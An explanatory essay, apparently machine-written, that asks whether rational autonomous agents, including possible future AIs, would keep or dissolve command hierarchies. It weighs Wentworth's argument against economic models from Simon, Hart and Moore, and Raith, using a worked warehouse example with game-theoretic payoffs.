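# Whether rational autonomous agents would keep or dissolve command hierarchies

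## What a command hierarchy is, and what else could coordinate agents

In a command hierarchy, each agent takes orders from the agent above it, up to one at the top that takes orders from nobody. Armies, ministries and most large companies are organized this way. "Agent" here means anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. The question is whether agents that care only about their goals and decide for themselves whether to comply would stay in a command hierarchy once they had the choice.

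Since the 1930s, economists have asked why so much work is done under bosses when people could simply buy and sell each other's services. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up a version of this question. The AI researcher John Wentworth, in *Three Notions of “Power”*, guesses that highly capable agents would have little use for ranking and would coordinate by other means. But in some economic models, such as Hart and Moore's in *On the Design of Hierarchies* (2005), rational parties sometimes do best by agreeing on a chain of command in advance. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "hierarchy".

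### Rational agents and authority

An agent is instrumentally rational when it adopts suitable means to its ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking, for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. The definition puts no limit on the ends. The Stanford entry describes a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and intends to press the button that will do it. His intentions fit his aims perfectly, even if they are wrong in other ways.

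An instrumentally rational agent could, in principle, have ruling over others as its final goal. The debate over command hierarchies mostly sets such agents aside and asks about those that value rank or obedience only as a means. These agents obey if obeying serves their goals better than their other options do. People may well be different. Wentworth thinks humans want dominance and submission more or less for their own sake. If he is right, the prevalence of bosses among humans is weaker evidence about rational agents than it seems.

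Authority is an accepted right to choose another agent's action within some range. It differs from expertise in that a directive gives its recipient a reason to act, while an expert's judgment gives a reason to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis. Authority also differs from persuasion. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff describes obedience as doing something because someone said to. A worker who moves to the loading bay because the manager has shown that it is short-handed is taking advice rather than obeying.

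The scope of a right to command matters as much as the right itself. In the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's analysis, an order excludes some reasons from consideration but not others. An employee might have to follow a manager's instruction despite thinking another task more efficient, but not if the employee thinks the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Economists reached a similar idea by studying contracts. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) distinguished the sales contract, in which a seller promises a particular thing, from the employment contract, in which a worker lets the boss choose the task later, and asked what limits the parties would rationally place on that choice. In his account, the worker accepts authority only over a restricted set of actions, the worker's "area of acceptance" (quoted in Aghion and Tirole, 1997, *Formal and Real Authority*).

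Political philosophers mostly ask when authority is justified, but whether agents would keep or dissolve a hierarchy depends on what those philosophers call de facto authority. This exists, whether or not it is justified, where subjects generally obey because enough of them accept the commander's right to command. A purely instrumental agent only has to treat the order as settling what it will do, even if it doesn't think that right is morally sound.

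### Four things that go by the name of hierarchy

Specialists use the word "hierarchy" loosely. Romme, in *Ladders of Authority, Status, Responsibility and Ideology*, drew on 190 publications in management research and found the four meanings listed in his title. Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity*, extended the word to systems such as a cell and its proteins, though he granted that it had generally meant subordination by an authority relation. A different division is more useful for agents deciding whether to take orders, as a small example shows. Suppose ten agents, A to J, run a warehouse with one forklift. They receive goods from lorries, shelve them and send out parcels.

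The command hierarchy in dispute is a chain of authority. Among ten agents, for example, B and C answer to A, and the other seven answer to B or C. When A wants the loading bay clear by noon, A tells B, B tells D to take the forklift there, and D goes, even if D thinks the shelves are more urgent. Hart and Moore formalize this by giving each asset a list of agents in order of seniority. The most senior agent with an idea for the asset gets to act on it. If the forklift's list runs A, B, D, then D's plan goes ahead whenever A and B have none. Seniority matters only when plans conflict.

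The same tree could carry information without orders. D and the other shelvers count stock and send the figures to B, the packers send theirs to C, and A turns the totals into a forecast that all ten can read. Each agent then decides for itself what to do with the forecast. This is an information hierarchy, and its diagram would look exactly like that of the chain of command. Lederer's *Economics of Information Processing in Operations Organizations* models management in a similar way, with production at the end nodes of a tree and higher nodes combining the data from lower ones.

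Hart and Moore remark that, a few papers aside, the economic literature on hierarchy does not deal with authority. In much of it, one individual being above another means that the lower one provides information to the higher. *On the Design of Hierarchies* (Hart and Moore 1999), an earlier version of the same paper, adds that the hierarchies in this literature could describe production in the whole United States as well as production inside Microsoft. Some of the models come from team theory, which assumes that everyone shares one goal, so they hardly address why anyone would obey.

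A proof that ten agents save time by passing reports up a tree therefore gives them a reason to build a reporting system, but it doesn't give D a reason to drop what it is doing when B says so. Likewise, an argument against the reporting tree is not automatically an argument against the right to give orders. If A cannot keep up with the reports, the agents could send them elsewhere and still let A break ties over the forklift.

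A dominance ranking needs neither orders nor reports. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe's work on chickens a century ago. *DomArchive*, a collection of published dominance data, defines a dominance relationship as a predictable asymmetry between two animals, one of which typically yields to the other. The hierarchy is the structure that emerges from all these pairwise relationships. In the warehouse, F yields whenever E and F both reach for the forklift, G yields to F, and G also yields to E. E gets the forklift first but never tells F which shelf to fill.

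Wentworth uses "dominance" for this stable pattern of backing down. A critic writing as tailcalled in the discussion of the essay uses it for the ability to make credible threats, and regards backing down as the main sign of that ability. The distinction matters for rational agents because an agent with no instinct to defer would stop stepping aside for E out of habit, but would still do so if E could wreck its stock and had reason to.

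Finally, suppose that J controls the doors and the power supply. J shuts out any agent that steals or breaks a deal, and otherwise leaves the other nine to trade, swap and argue as they please. J is a single enforcer. Wentworth, answering the objection that a monopoly on violence is basically the same thing as a dominance hierarchy, describes a government of this type as "one layer of dominance, but no further hierarchy beneath". In the terms used here he has a point, since J directs nobody's work and no middle rank passes orders down. This leaves open whether an agent in J's position would stop at enforcement.

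### Other ways to coordinate

Simon (1991) imagines a visitor from Mars whose telescope reveals social structure. The visitor sees firms as solid green areas, market transactions as red lines between them, and lines of authority as pale blue lines inside them. Market transactions and authority already coexist, and the dispute is over how much authority would remain among agents free to choose.

Every method of coordination uses resources. Transaction costs are the resources spent on finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them, and much of the economic case for bosses rests on the claim that giving an order uses fewer.

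In a market, E pays for an hour of the forklift, and if D needs it more, D outbids E. Who gets the forklift then depends on bargaining power, the ability to get things from others in exchange, which is usually measured in money.

Contracts bind agents over time. For example, D might promise on Monday to shelve forty pallets by Friday for a set fee. This contract specifies D's action in advance, whereas an employment contract would let someone else choose it later. If something unforeseen happens, the parties can renegotiate. The Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Hart and Moore concede that this makes their assumption of hierarchical decision-making controversial.

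Norms and reputation work through memory. Everyone knows F once left the bay blocked, so nobody will swap a shift with F until its conduct improves. Wentworth points out that people often coordinate this way at small and medium scale. He suspects it scales badly for humans partly because a person can keep track of only so many others.

The ten could also vote on which lorry to unload first. The losers must go along with a decision they opposed, as they would under command, but no single agent has a standing right to decide.

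A fixed protocol is a rule that settles cases without anyone deciding them, such as "first come, first served" or "the lowest number goes first". Hart and Moore mention first come, first served in a footnote, though they doubt it would help in their model. In the later version, they compare their problem to the one faced by a computer's operating system, which must rank programs instantly when several need the same processors. Protocol and command are hard to tell apart here, because a seniority list that everyone agreed on beforehand is itself a kind of protocol. It counts as command because the senior agent may then choose, case by case, what happens.

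### Equilibrium and shared signals

Two of the warehouse agents, D and E, meet head-on in a narrow aisle. Each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, both get through, and the one that goes first saves more time. If both go they jam, and if both wait nothing happens. Suppose the gains are as follows, with D's first in each pair:

| | E goes | E waits |
|---|---|---|
| **D goes** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
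| **D waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. "D goes, E waits" is an equilibrium because D's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it waited, and E's would fall from 1 to 0 if it went. "E goes, D waits" is another, for the same reason. Both agents can work this out and still jam, since neither knows which equilibrium the other has in mind.

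There is also an equilibrium in which each agent goes at random with probability 2/3. The expected payoff is then 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for going and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for waiting, so neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. But they get stuck five times in nine, and each averages less than the agent that waits its turn in the orderly version.

A shared signal solves this problem. It can be anything that all the agents observe and can base their actions on, such as a coin toss, a rule or an announcement. Suppose a lamp over the aisle shows D's colour or E's at random, half the time each, and the agent whose colour shows goes first. Each agent then expects a payoff of 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the lamp while the other follows it. A standing rule or an announcement from A would also prevent the jam. If A announces "D first", E does best to wait, even if A can't punish it, because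 it expects D to go. An order can therefore work without force or special knowledge behind it, but a lamp can prevent the same jam without a boss.

### What it means to keep or dissolve a hierarchy

Agents keep a hierarchy if no agent, and no group able to act together, both prefers to leave and can. They dissolve it when enough of them leave that no chain of command remains. If only D leaves and the others stay under A, the hierarchy has shrunk but not dissolved.

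Replacing the ruler does not dissolve a hierarchy either. As a commenter on Wentworth's essay points out, Zhu Di, the Ming emperor whom Wentworth takes as his model of dominance, came to power by overthrowing the previous emperor, Zhu Yunwen. China still had an emperor afterwards. Wentworth expects that hierarchies might cease to be a "stable equilibrium arrangement", for instance because most economic activity passes to AIs that coordinate in other ways.

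By the test above, whether agents keep a hierarchy depends on what they will do given their options, even if those options are dreadful. David Hume, in a case retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a man carried onto a ship against his will, who must obey the captain or throw himself into a stormy sea. Hume denied that the man consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard. The ship's hierarchy still survives under this test, because the man can jump but would rather not.

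The clause about groups matters because a hierarchy can be inefficient without being abandoned. Suppose that under A's command the nine other agents earn 10 a day each and A earns 15, for a total of 105. If all ten traded freely, they would earn 12 each, for a total of 120, but an agent that left alone would earn only 4. The hierarchy is inefficient, but no single agent will leave it. It will stay in place unless the nine can make a binding agreement to leave together, in which case they will leave and could even pay A for its loss.

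Agents may also leave a hierarchy that produces more than they would without it. Suppose command produces 120 a day, of which A keeps 48 and the nine get 8 each. Suppose also that if the nine left together, they would earn 10 each and A, alone in the building, would earn 5. Total output would fall from 120 to 95, but the nine would still leave. A could keep them by taking a smaller share, provided they believed A would not raise it later.

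## The case that capable agents would dissolve command hierarchies

Wentworth's argument starts from a distinction between three kinds of power, which he illustrates with three people in *Three Notions of “Power”*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Zhu Di, the Ming emperor, had dominance, since everyone in his empire was expected to back down before him. Yet he sent foreign envoys home with gifts that were often worth more than the ones they had brought, which Wentworth takes as a sign that he had less bargaining power than his rank suggests. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power but little dominance. Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, when it had 13 employees, so he presumably became very rich while commanding almost nobody. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, had neither, but in 1774 he protected his wife and children from smallpox by infecting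 them with cowpox, 20 years before Edward Jenner popularized the technique. Louis XV of France, who had both authority and wealth, died of smallpox the same year.

Power in Jesty's sense is the ability to get what one wants. Wentworth guesses that highly capable agents would rely on this and on bargaining power, and would make little use of dominance. In the essay and his replies to comments on it, he gives ranking's crudeness as a way to avoid fights as one reason. He also thinks that management hierarchies pass on little information and motivate people badly, and that a mind able to fix these problems would not need subordinates. He adds that reputation could play a larger role among minds with better memories than ours.

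### Ranking as a way to avoid fights

Wentworth calls dominance a "simple evolved hack" by which agents of fairly low ability avoid costly fights. Biologists study this with the hawk-dove game, in which two agents want the same prize. Each can play hawk, which means escalating, or dove, which means retreating if the other escalates. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and the loser of a fight suffers a cost of 10. One agent's payoffs are then:

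| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Plays dove** | 0 | 2 |

Two hawks have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages −3. Two doves get 2 each on average.

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) showed that if nothing distinguishes the two agents, the stable outcome is for each to play hawk with a probability equal to the prize divided by the cost of a fight, which here is 0.4. Playing hawk then earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and playing dove earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Together the agents get 2.4 from a prize worth 4. They lose the other 1.6 in fights, which happen 16% of the time and cost the agents a combined 10.

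Now suppose the agents are ranked, and the higher one plays hawk while the lower one plays dove. The higher agent gets 4, the lower gets 0, and they never fight. The lower agent can't gain by playing hawk too, because it would expect −3 from the fight. The ranking is therefore stable even if neither agent cares about rank, and even though the lower agent would expect more (1.2) without one.

The ranking doesn't have to reflect strength. Maynard Smith and Parker found that a difference unrelated to strength or the value of the prize, such as who got there first, can settle contests without a fight. The opposite rule, that the latecomer wins, is also stable. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes work by van Doorn and colleagues on animals of identical ability, in which one possible equilibrium makes the loser of an earlier fight dominant.

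If an arbitrary difference between two agents can settle which one backs down, so can a fair coin. The winner of the toss plays hawk and the loser plays dove. The loser has the same choice as the lower-ranked agent, 0 for backing down or −3 for fighting, so it also backs down. Before the toss, each agent expects a payoff of 2, compared with 1.2 without any convention. Software agents, unlike hens, might easily have a coin that both can see and trust. To this extent the game supports Wentworth, because agents with better signals could do without the ranking.

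Deciding by coin flip is no more efficient than deciding by rank, since one agent gets the full prize of 4 either way. The coin flip only shifts 2, on average, from the higher-ranked agent to the lower-ranked one. The higher-ranked agent has no reason to agree to that, so this doesn't show that capable agents would dissolve the hierarchy.

The coin also works only if the agents are fairly evenly matched. If the stronger agent wins a fight with probability p, it expects 4p − 10(1 − p) from fighting, which is positive once p exceeds 5/7. An agent that wins eight fights in ten expects 1.2 from fighting after a lost toss and 0 from backing down, so it will ignore the coin. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) simulated repeated contests between animals of unequal strength. Sharing was stable only when fights did little harm and the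 animals were similar in strength, while dominance was stable in most other situations. The simulation included no outside signal such as a coin, but the calculation above suggests that agents would ignore such a signal if the gap in strength were large.

It is less clear that ranking results from low ability. In *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies* (Huang and Wu, 2021), each agent can remember the identities of only a limited number of others. With enough memory, a complete ranking gives the population its highest total payoff. When agents can remember only one other, small populations do best with a single despot and no ranking among the rest. Better memory thus leads to more ranking, which fits poorly with Wentworth's view. However, the model includes only a convention that favours the higher-ranked agent, so extra memory could not have supported any other. Huang and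 Wu also mention a model by Doi and Nakamaru that fits his view better. In it, agents with limited memory benefit from inferring ranks they haven't tested (if A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C), at least when fights do little harm.

Real animals do not always form a linear ranking. In the 1922 study that Strauss and colleagues quote, Schjelderup-Ebbe "quite frequently" found triangles, in which A pecks B, B pecks C and C pecks A. However, Wentworth's *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* (2024) cites an experiment in which all ten groups of hens settled into a linear order within a day or two. *Game theory in biology* notes that forming a hierarchy can involve recognizing individuals, so it may demand more of an animal than a single contest does.

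### Information and incentives under a boss

The hawk-dove game has little bearing on chains of command, because hens that back down from each other are not taking orders. Wentworth discusses chains of command separately, in a reply to a commenter in *Three Notions of “Power”*, where he compares management with markets. In a market, sellers learn from prices what others want, and they earn money by supplying it. He thinks management hierarchies have almost no built-in way to provide either that information or that incentive. They can work while the person at the top can keep track of everything. Past a very small size, he says, companies mostly wait for their top executives' attention, because people lower down lack the information and incentives to coordinate across departments. He offers this as something anyone can see in real companies and gives no figures.

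In the ten-agent warehouse, suppose D, a shelver under B, needs the forklift that a packer under C is using. If the request has to follow the chain of command, it goes from D to B to A to C to the packer, and the answer comes back the same way, for a total of eight messages. A has to handle every such request between the two teams. In a market, D makes the packer an offer and gets an answer. The offer also shows how much D wants the forklift, because D has to pay, whereas under command D can describe every job as urgent without paying anything.

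Wentworth argues that an AI capable enough to keep track of everything in a large hierarchy and make it run well would have no use for one. Human bosses need employees partly because they have only two hands, but such an AI could do all the work itself. He reasons that if several agents are coordinating at all, then no single mind could have done everything. A commenter who disagrees with him about force similarly argues that a dominant AI wouldn't need a market, because it could handle everything itself.

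This reasoning has some gaps. Wentworth is right that a hierarchy makes little sense if one agent can do everything, but an agent that can't do all the work might still be able to keep up with directing it. Deciding which lorry to unload first takes much less work than unloading ten lorries. There might also be several agents because different people built them for different purposes, rather than because the work was too much for one mind.

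He also says that markets work well only if people can divide production into standard intermediate goods that a buyer can check. Shelving forty pallets meets this condition, because anyone can count pallets. Redesigning the warehouse probably doesn't, because the position of the shelves depends on the position of the packing tables, and half a plan is hard to judge. For work of this kind, the comparison with markets gives no reason to expect hierarchies to disappear.

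Work that is hard to check causes trouble for commanders as well as buyers. According to Wentworth, there was no market for protection against smallpox in 1774 largely because nobody knew how to provide it, or because most people couldn't tell the real method from the many fakes. Louis XV could have ordered his doctors to keep him safe, but the order wouldn't have helped him work out which doctor was right. The case for command therefore depends on its handling this problem better than contracts do.

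Besides markets, Wentworth names norms and reputation as ways agents could coordinate without hierarchy. One commenter guessed that he was relying on logical and functional decision theory (LDT and FDT), under which agents that reason in similar ways might cooperate without enforcement. He replied that this was one possibility, but that he would expect capable agents to find non-hierarchical ways to coordinate even if it failed.

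### Whether reputation could work at scale

Wentworth suspects that reputation works less well in larger human groups partly because people can remember only so many acquaintances. If so, minds without this limit might not need the formal rules and central enforcement that large human groups use instead.

He had described such a change in an earlier essay, *From Personal to Prison Gangs*, which draws on a book by David Friedman. Until the 1960s, California had about 5,000 prisoners, with around 1,000 in a typical prison, and they lived by an unwritten code. Inmates who cheated others lost the respect of other prisoners and became acceptable targets for predators. By 1970 there were more than 25,000 prisoners, and the number later passed 170,000. Prisoners also moved often between prisons. Nobody could keep track of so many people, and gangs took over. They often wrote down their rules, and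 their leaders punished their own affiliates and negotiated with other gangs. An inmate now had to know only how each gang behaved. The homicide rate fell sharply, since gangs dislike the lockdowns that follow a killing.

If the code failed because prisoners couldn't remember enough people, Wentworth has a good point. A record of how 170,000 individuals have behaved is tiny for a computer. Online reviews are a similar record, though he writes in the essay that they are the only example he could think of where technology lets reputation scale up.

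But in Asterisk's *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, the researcher David Skarbek says that the old norms worked well only in communities that were both small and relatively homogeneous, where people largely agreed on what counted as a violation. More memory would not produce that agreement. If D thinks a late delivery is a breach of trust and E thinks it is normal, the others won't know whom to avoid, even with a perfect record of every delivery.

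A further problem is that perfect information doesn't necessarily make enforcers redundant. *Sustaining Cooperation*, a model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, compares two ways of dealing with cheats. The whole community can stop cooperating, or specialized enforcers can punish the offender. When the enforcers are effective enough, the best arrangement leaves ordinary offenders to them, even if everyone can see every action. A general withdrawal of cooperation would reduce the punishment that enforcers were willing to impose, so the community reserves that threat for disciplining the enforcers. This is only a partial problem for Wentworth, because he accepts that there might be a single enforcer, and because punishing cheats doesn't require anyone to direct other agents' work.

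### From inefficient to abandoned

Wentworth expects hierarchies to become unstable because command wastes a great deal. But if he is right about the waste, it already exists in organizations that last for decades. In *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?*, he tentatively attributes this to managers who like having people under them and keep hiring until the budget runs out. Agents that value rank only as a means would not do this. He also explains why competitors don't drive such organizations out, and part of that explanation would apply to any agent. Some organizations have a natural monopoly or a government budget, and others, as in healthcare, have customers whose choices depend little on performance. He sees relatively more small companies in fields such as restaurants and high-frequency trading, where competition has more effect. An agent that valued rank only as a means could therefore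 keep a protected hierarchy going for as long as it gained from being in charge.

In the hawk-dove game, replacing rank with a coin toss can benefit half the agents and hurt the other half. Suppose ten agents are ranked from top to bottom, and each faces a randomly chosen opponent every day for a prize of 4. If the higher-ranked agent always takes the prize, an agent's expected payoff is 4 times the share of the others that rank below it. The top agent gets 4, the fifth expects about 2.2, the sixth about 1.8 and the last gets nothing. If a coin toss decided who got the prize, they would all expect 2, so the top five would lose by switching and the bottom five would gain. Since the total is the same either way, the bottom five couldn't compensate the top five for their losses and still gain.

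A low-ranked agent that switched to the coin on its own would get −3 whenever it won the toss against a higher-ranked opponent, because the opponent would still play hawk. If all five low-ranked agents switched together, and the top five believed the others would never back down, the top five would do best to accept the coin. But the top five could make the same threat to keep the ranking.

When the hierarchy does waste something, a side payment can keep it in place. In the earlier example, A earns 15 a day under command and the others earn 10 each, while free trade would give all ten 12. If the nine plan to leave together and the plan fails unless all of them join, A could offer one of them 12.5 to stay and keep 12.5 for itself. Both would then earn more than under free trade, and the hierarchy would survive.

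The other eight can beat this offer. A will pay no more than 13, because beyond that it would earn less than the 12 it could get from free trade. If the eight add 2 a day between them to the wavering agent's 12, it gets 14 and they still earn 11.75 each. In this example, the side that wants the more productive arrangement can outbid the other side, provided bargaining uses up little of the gain and promises are binding. Probably the best defence of Wentworth's conclusion is that agents good enough at coordinating to work without a boss should also be good at coordinating their departure. However, the wavering agent has to believe that the others will pay once they have left, and intelligence alone doesn't make their promise binding.

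Business could also pass to the non-hierarchical AIs that Wentworth expects, without any of A's nine subordinates having to be persuaded to walk out. However well these newcomers traded, they would still need resources, such as a building and a forklift in the warehouse example. A commenter on *Three Notions of “Power”* points out that if property rights hold, humans would own most resources at first, and the economy would take time to adjust.

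Owning the building doesn't give A a reason to keep giving orders, though. A could let the other nine trade freely and charge each of them 1 a day. Each would earn 11 instead of 10, and A would earn 21 instead of 15. Wentworth suspects that a government interested only in resources would similarly protect property and contracts in return for moderate taxes, and he thinks real governments don't because humans crave dominance. The arrangement works only if A can still collect the fee after it stops running the warehouse. The nine would also want assurance that A won't raise the fee from 1 to 3 once they have reorganized their work around trade.

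## The case that rational agents would keep a chain of command

Most people who work in a modern economy are employees. In 1991 Simon asked why they aren't all independent contractors, selling their services one job at a time. A's nine subordinates would be doing much the same if A stopped giving orders and charged them a fee. Simon had already given an answer in 1951. If nobody knows yet which task will be worth doing, a worker can gain by selling an employer the right to choose the task later. This explanation doesn't require anyone to enjoy rank or fear violence.

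### Selling the right to choose

Simon built a formal model of an idea that the economist Ronald Coase had put forward in 1937, that authority helps a firm adapt to events. A small example shows how it works. On Monday, an employer and a worker agree on terms for Tuesday, which is equally likely to be a delivery day or a dispatch day. Two tasks might need doing:

| Task | Worth to employer, delivery day | Worth to employer, dispatch day | Cost to worker |
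|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Packing | 2 | 10 | 4 |

If they agree in advance on unloading, the work is worth 6 to the employer on average. Subtracting the worker's cost of 3 leaves a surplus of 3 to share. Agreeing on packing instead would leave only 2.

Suppose instead that the worker agrees, for a fixed wage, to do whichever of the two tasks the employer picks on Tuesday morning. The employer will pick unloading on a delivery day, for a surplus of 7, and packing on a dispatch day, for a surplus of 6. The average surplus is 6.5. A wage of 6.75 would give each party 3.25, which is more than the whole surplus from the best fixed task. A self-interested worker would therefore rather take orders than sell a particular service in advance.

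They could also wait and negotiate on Tuesday. They would choose the same tasks, so the surplus would again be 6.5, minus the cost of negotiating. A contract that specified unloading on delivery days and packing on dispatch days would also earn 6.5 without a boss. The case for authority therefore depends on the parties being unable to list the possible situations in advance, or being unable to prove to an outsider which one has arisen.

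Letting the employer choose the task makes sense here because the choice matters more to the employer. Switching tasks changes the employer's benefit by 8 but the worker's cost by only 1. At a fixed wage, the worker would always choose unloading, and the surplus would fall back to 3. Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, refines Simon's model and finds that letting the worker choose is efficient when costs vary more than benefits. Even then, the employer might prefer to keep the authority.

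The employer's authority also needs limits. Once the two parties have agreed on a wage, the employer has no reason to consider the worker's costs. Suppose the employer could also order a double shift, which is worth 11 to the employer on either kind of day and costs the worker 9. The employer would always order it, because 11 is more than 10, and the surplus would fall to 2. A worker who expected this would demand a wage of at least 9, leaving the employer with at most 2 instead of 3.25. Both parties therefore do better if the agreement excludes double shifts. They could also allow double shifts at a surcharge of 6. The employer would then get 5 from a double shift and 10 from the right ordinary task, so it wouldn't order double shifts.

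On the day itself, the employer would still gain 1 by breaking the agreement and ordering a double shift without the surcharge, so something has to prevent this. Raith quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, for whom the employee's freedom to leave limits the boss's authority. Baudry and Tinel point out that employees can also gain power over time by building up resources specific to the firm. If only D knows where everything is in the warehouse, A will be more reluctant to give an order that might make D quit.

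### What it costs to renegotiate

In the example, authority is better than negotiating every morning only because negotiation has a cost, and without that cost the two would be equally good. Raith argues that contracting adapts work to events just as well as employment does. A company that needs help with its database rather than its website can get it from either an independent specialist or an employee. But the specialist can refuse or ask for more money, while the employee has already agreed to work at a set wage.

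Much of the waste in haggling between humans is time, which software might reduce to almost nothing. In Raith's model, the waste comes instead from each side having private information. Suppose a day's work is always worth 10 to the employer. It costs the worker either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and only the worker knows which. If the employer offers 8 each morning, the worker always accepts and the employer gains 2 a day. If the employer offers 2, the worker accepts only on days when the work costs 2, but the employer gains 8 on those days, or 4 a day on average. The employer will therefore offer 2, and on half the days no work gets done, even though it would have been worth 10 and cost only 8.

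Daily bargaining thus produces an average surplus of 4. If the worker promised to turn up every day, the average surplus would be 5, which is 10 minus an average cost of 5. At a wage of 5.5, the employer would get 4.5 and the worker 0.5, so both would gain, provided the worker valued the job enough to turn up on high-cost days. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve the problem with daily bargaining, because the worker would still gain by claiming that low-cost days were high-cost.

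An employer can also profit from employment when it is inefficient. Suppose the worker's cost is 2, 5 or 11, with equal probability. The employer's best daily offer is 5, which the worker accepts two days in three. The employer then averages about 3.3 and the worker 1. If the worker turns up every day, their combined surplus averages only 4, because some of the work costs more than it is worth. But the employer can keep nearly all of it if other workers are competing for the job. Raith assumes that workers have no wealth. A worker with savings could pay the employer up front to keep trading day by day, and both would be better off.

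Raith finds that employment is more attractive when two workers' outputs depend on each other, because buying their services separately costs more. It is less attractive when many workers can do the same job, because a company like Uber can offer a low price and expect at least one driver to take it. With a large supply of interchangeable agents, trade would probably be more attractive for the same reason.

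### Orders as short messages

In Simon's model, the employer can see which task is best, but in a larger group the relevant facts are scattered among the members. Arrow's *The Limits of Organization* (1974) defends authority as a way to reduce communication. Collecting the facts in one place takes fewer messages than sending them to everybody, and sending out the resulting decision takes less communication than sending out all the facts behind it.

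Suppose each of the ten warehouse agents knows one fact that matters for planning the day, and each message carries one fact or one instruction. If all ten are to decide with full knowledge, each must tell the other nine, which takes 90 messages. Routing the facts through A doesn't reduce the total if A passes them all on, because A receives nine messages and then sends nine to each of the other nine agents. But if A decides and sends each agent one instruction, the total falls to 18 messages, and only A has to work out the plan. With 1,000 agents, sharing every fact would take 999,000 messages, while having A decide would take 1,998.

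A could send the same short messages as advice instead of orders, and that would be enough if all ten agents shared a goal. If their goals differ, D might wonder whether A's suggestion serves D's interests or A's. To check, D would need the facts behind the suggestion, which would require the extra messages again. Authority avoids those messages because D has agreed to act without seeing the reasons.

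A price is also a short message, so this argument is stronger against deciding everything by discussion than against markets. According to *The Limits of Organization by Kenneth J. Arrow* (Ito, 1998), a reader's summary of the book, Arrow first argues that the price system can't do everything needed. He also wants responsibility to balance authority, to prevent or limit errors. In the warehouse, a single mistake by A could misdirect all ten agents. But a reviewer who rechecked every decision would need all the reports A had received, which would use up part of the saving.

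### Who should be above whom

The arguments so far have involved only one boss. In the 1999 version of their paper, Hart and Moore explain how a chain forms. Owners have ultimate authority but limited time or capacity to use it, so they delegate to subordinates, who delegate further because their time is limited too.

The 2005 version of Hart and Moore's paper is about who should be senior when some agents specialize and others coordinate. In their model, each agent thinks about how to use certain assets and may have an idea. Suppose D thinks about the forklift, E thinks about the loading bay, and A thinks about how to use them together. A's ideas are worth nothing unless A gets both assets. D and E each have a 0.5 probability of having an idea worth 10, and A has a 0.2 probability of having one worth 30.

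If A is senior, A's ideas always go ahead and contribute 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average. When A has no idea, which is 80% of the time, D and E contribute an average of 10 between them, which adds 8 for a total of 14. If A is junior, D and E contribute the full 10, but A can act only when neither of them has an idea. This happens a quarter of the time, so A contributes 1.5 on average. The total is then 11.5, which is less than 14, so A should be senior.

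Now suppose A's ideas are worth only 12. A should then become a second forklift specialist instead of coordinating, which would bring the total to 12.5. If A did coordinate, the total would be slightly higher with A junior (10.6) than with A senior (10.4).

Hart and Moore prove a general version of this result. If every agent is equally able to do every task, then in the best hierarchy the agent less likely to have an idea is senior on any asset the two share. An agent whose ideas are rare and not especially valuable should be given a different task. Hart and Moore compare this to serving in tennis. Players try a fast serve first because it is more likely to win the point if it goes in, and use a slower, safer serve if it misses. Coordinators should therefore be senior if broad ideas are rarer than narrow ones. Hart and Moore consider this plausible, since people don't routinely discover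 a new direction for a whole organization.

They also show that if two agents each need both the forklift and the loading bay, it is never best for one to outrank the other on the forklift and rank below it on the loading bay, because they would block each other whenever both had ideas. The best hierarchy is a pyramid if the useful combinations of assets are also nested, meaning that when two overlap, one contains the other.

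In the model, whether a single hierarchy is best depends on how much a coordinating idea is worth. With four agents and the same probabilities, two separate firms are best if the idea is worth less than about 24. Between about 24 and 28, one firm with two coordinators above two specialists is best. Above that, it is best for all four agents to coordinate. A chain of command across the whole group is worthwhile only if the assets are much more valuable when used together.

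All of this depends on the agents being unable to renegotiate once they have their ideas. If they could renegotiate, the agent with the most valuable plan could pay the others to step aside, and seniority would matter much less. Hart and Moore describe hierarchy as a substitute for renegotiation. Renegotiation would not improve the outcome, though, if the useful combinations are nested and a broad idea is always worth at least as much as the narrow ones it displaces, because some pyramid then gives the best possible result every time.

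### Whether an order is only an offer

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz objected in 1972 that bosses have no special power. In a passage quoted by Bylund in *Ch. 5, Authority and Hierarchy*, they wrote that a firm has "no authority, no disciplinary action any different in the slightest degree" from ordinary market contracting. On their view, a manager who fires an employee is like a customer who stops buying from a grocer. Each can punish the other party only by ending the relationship or going to court over a broken agreement, and an employee can likewise end the relationship by quitting.

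Workers may even choose to hire a boss. *Alchian and Demsetz (1972), Dallas Cowboys Edition*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, repeats the economist Steven Cheung's example of workers who towed riverboats in China before the communist regime and agreed to the hiring of a monitor to whip them. The example supports the idea that self-interested people might choose to be under someone's command. Their consent makes the arrangement a contract, but the monitor still has power over them that an ordinary supplier would not have.

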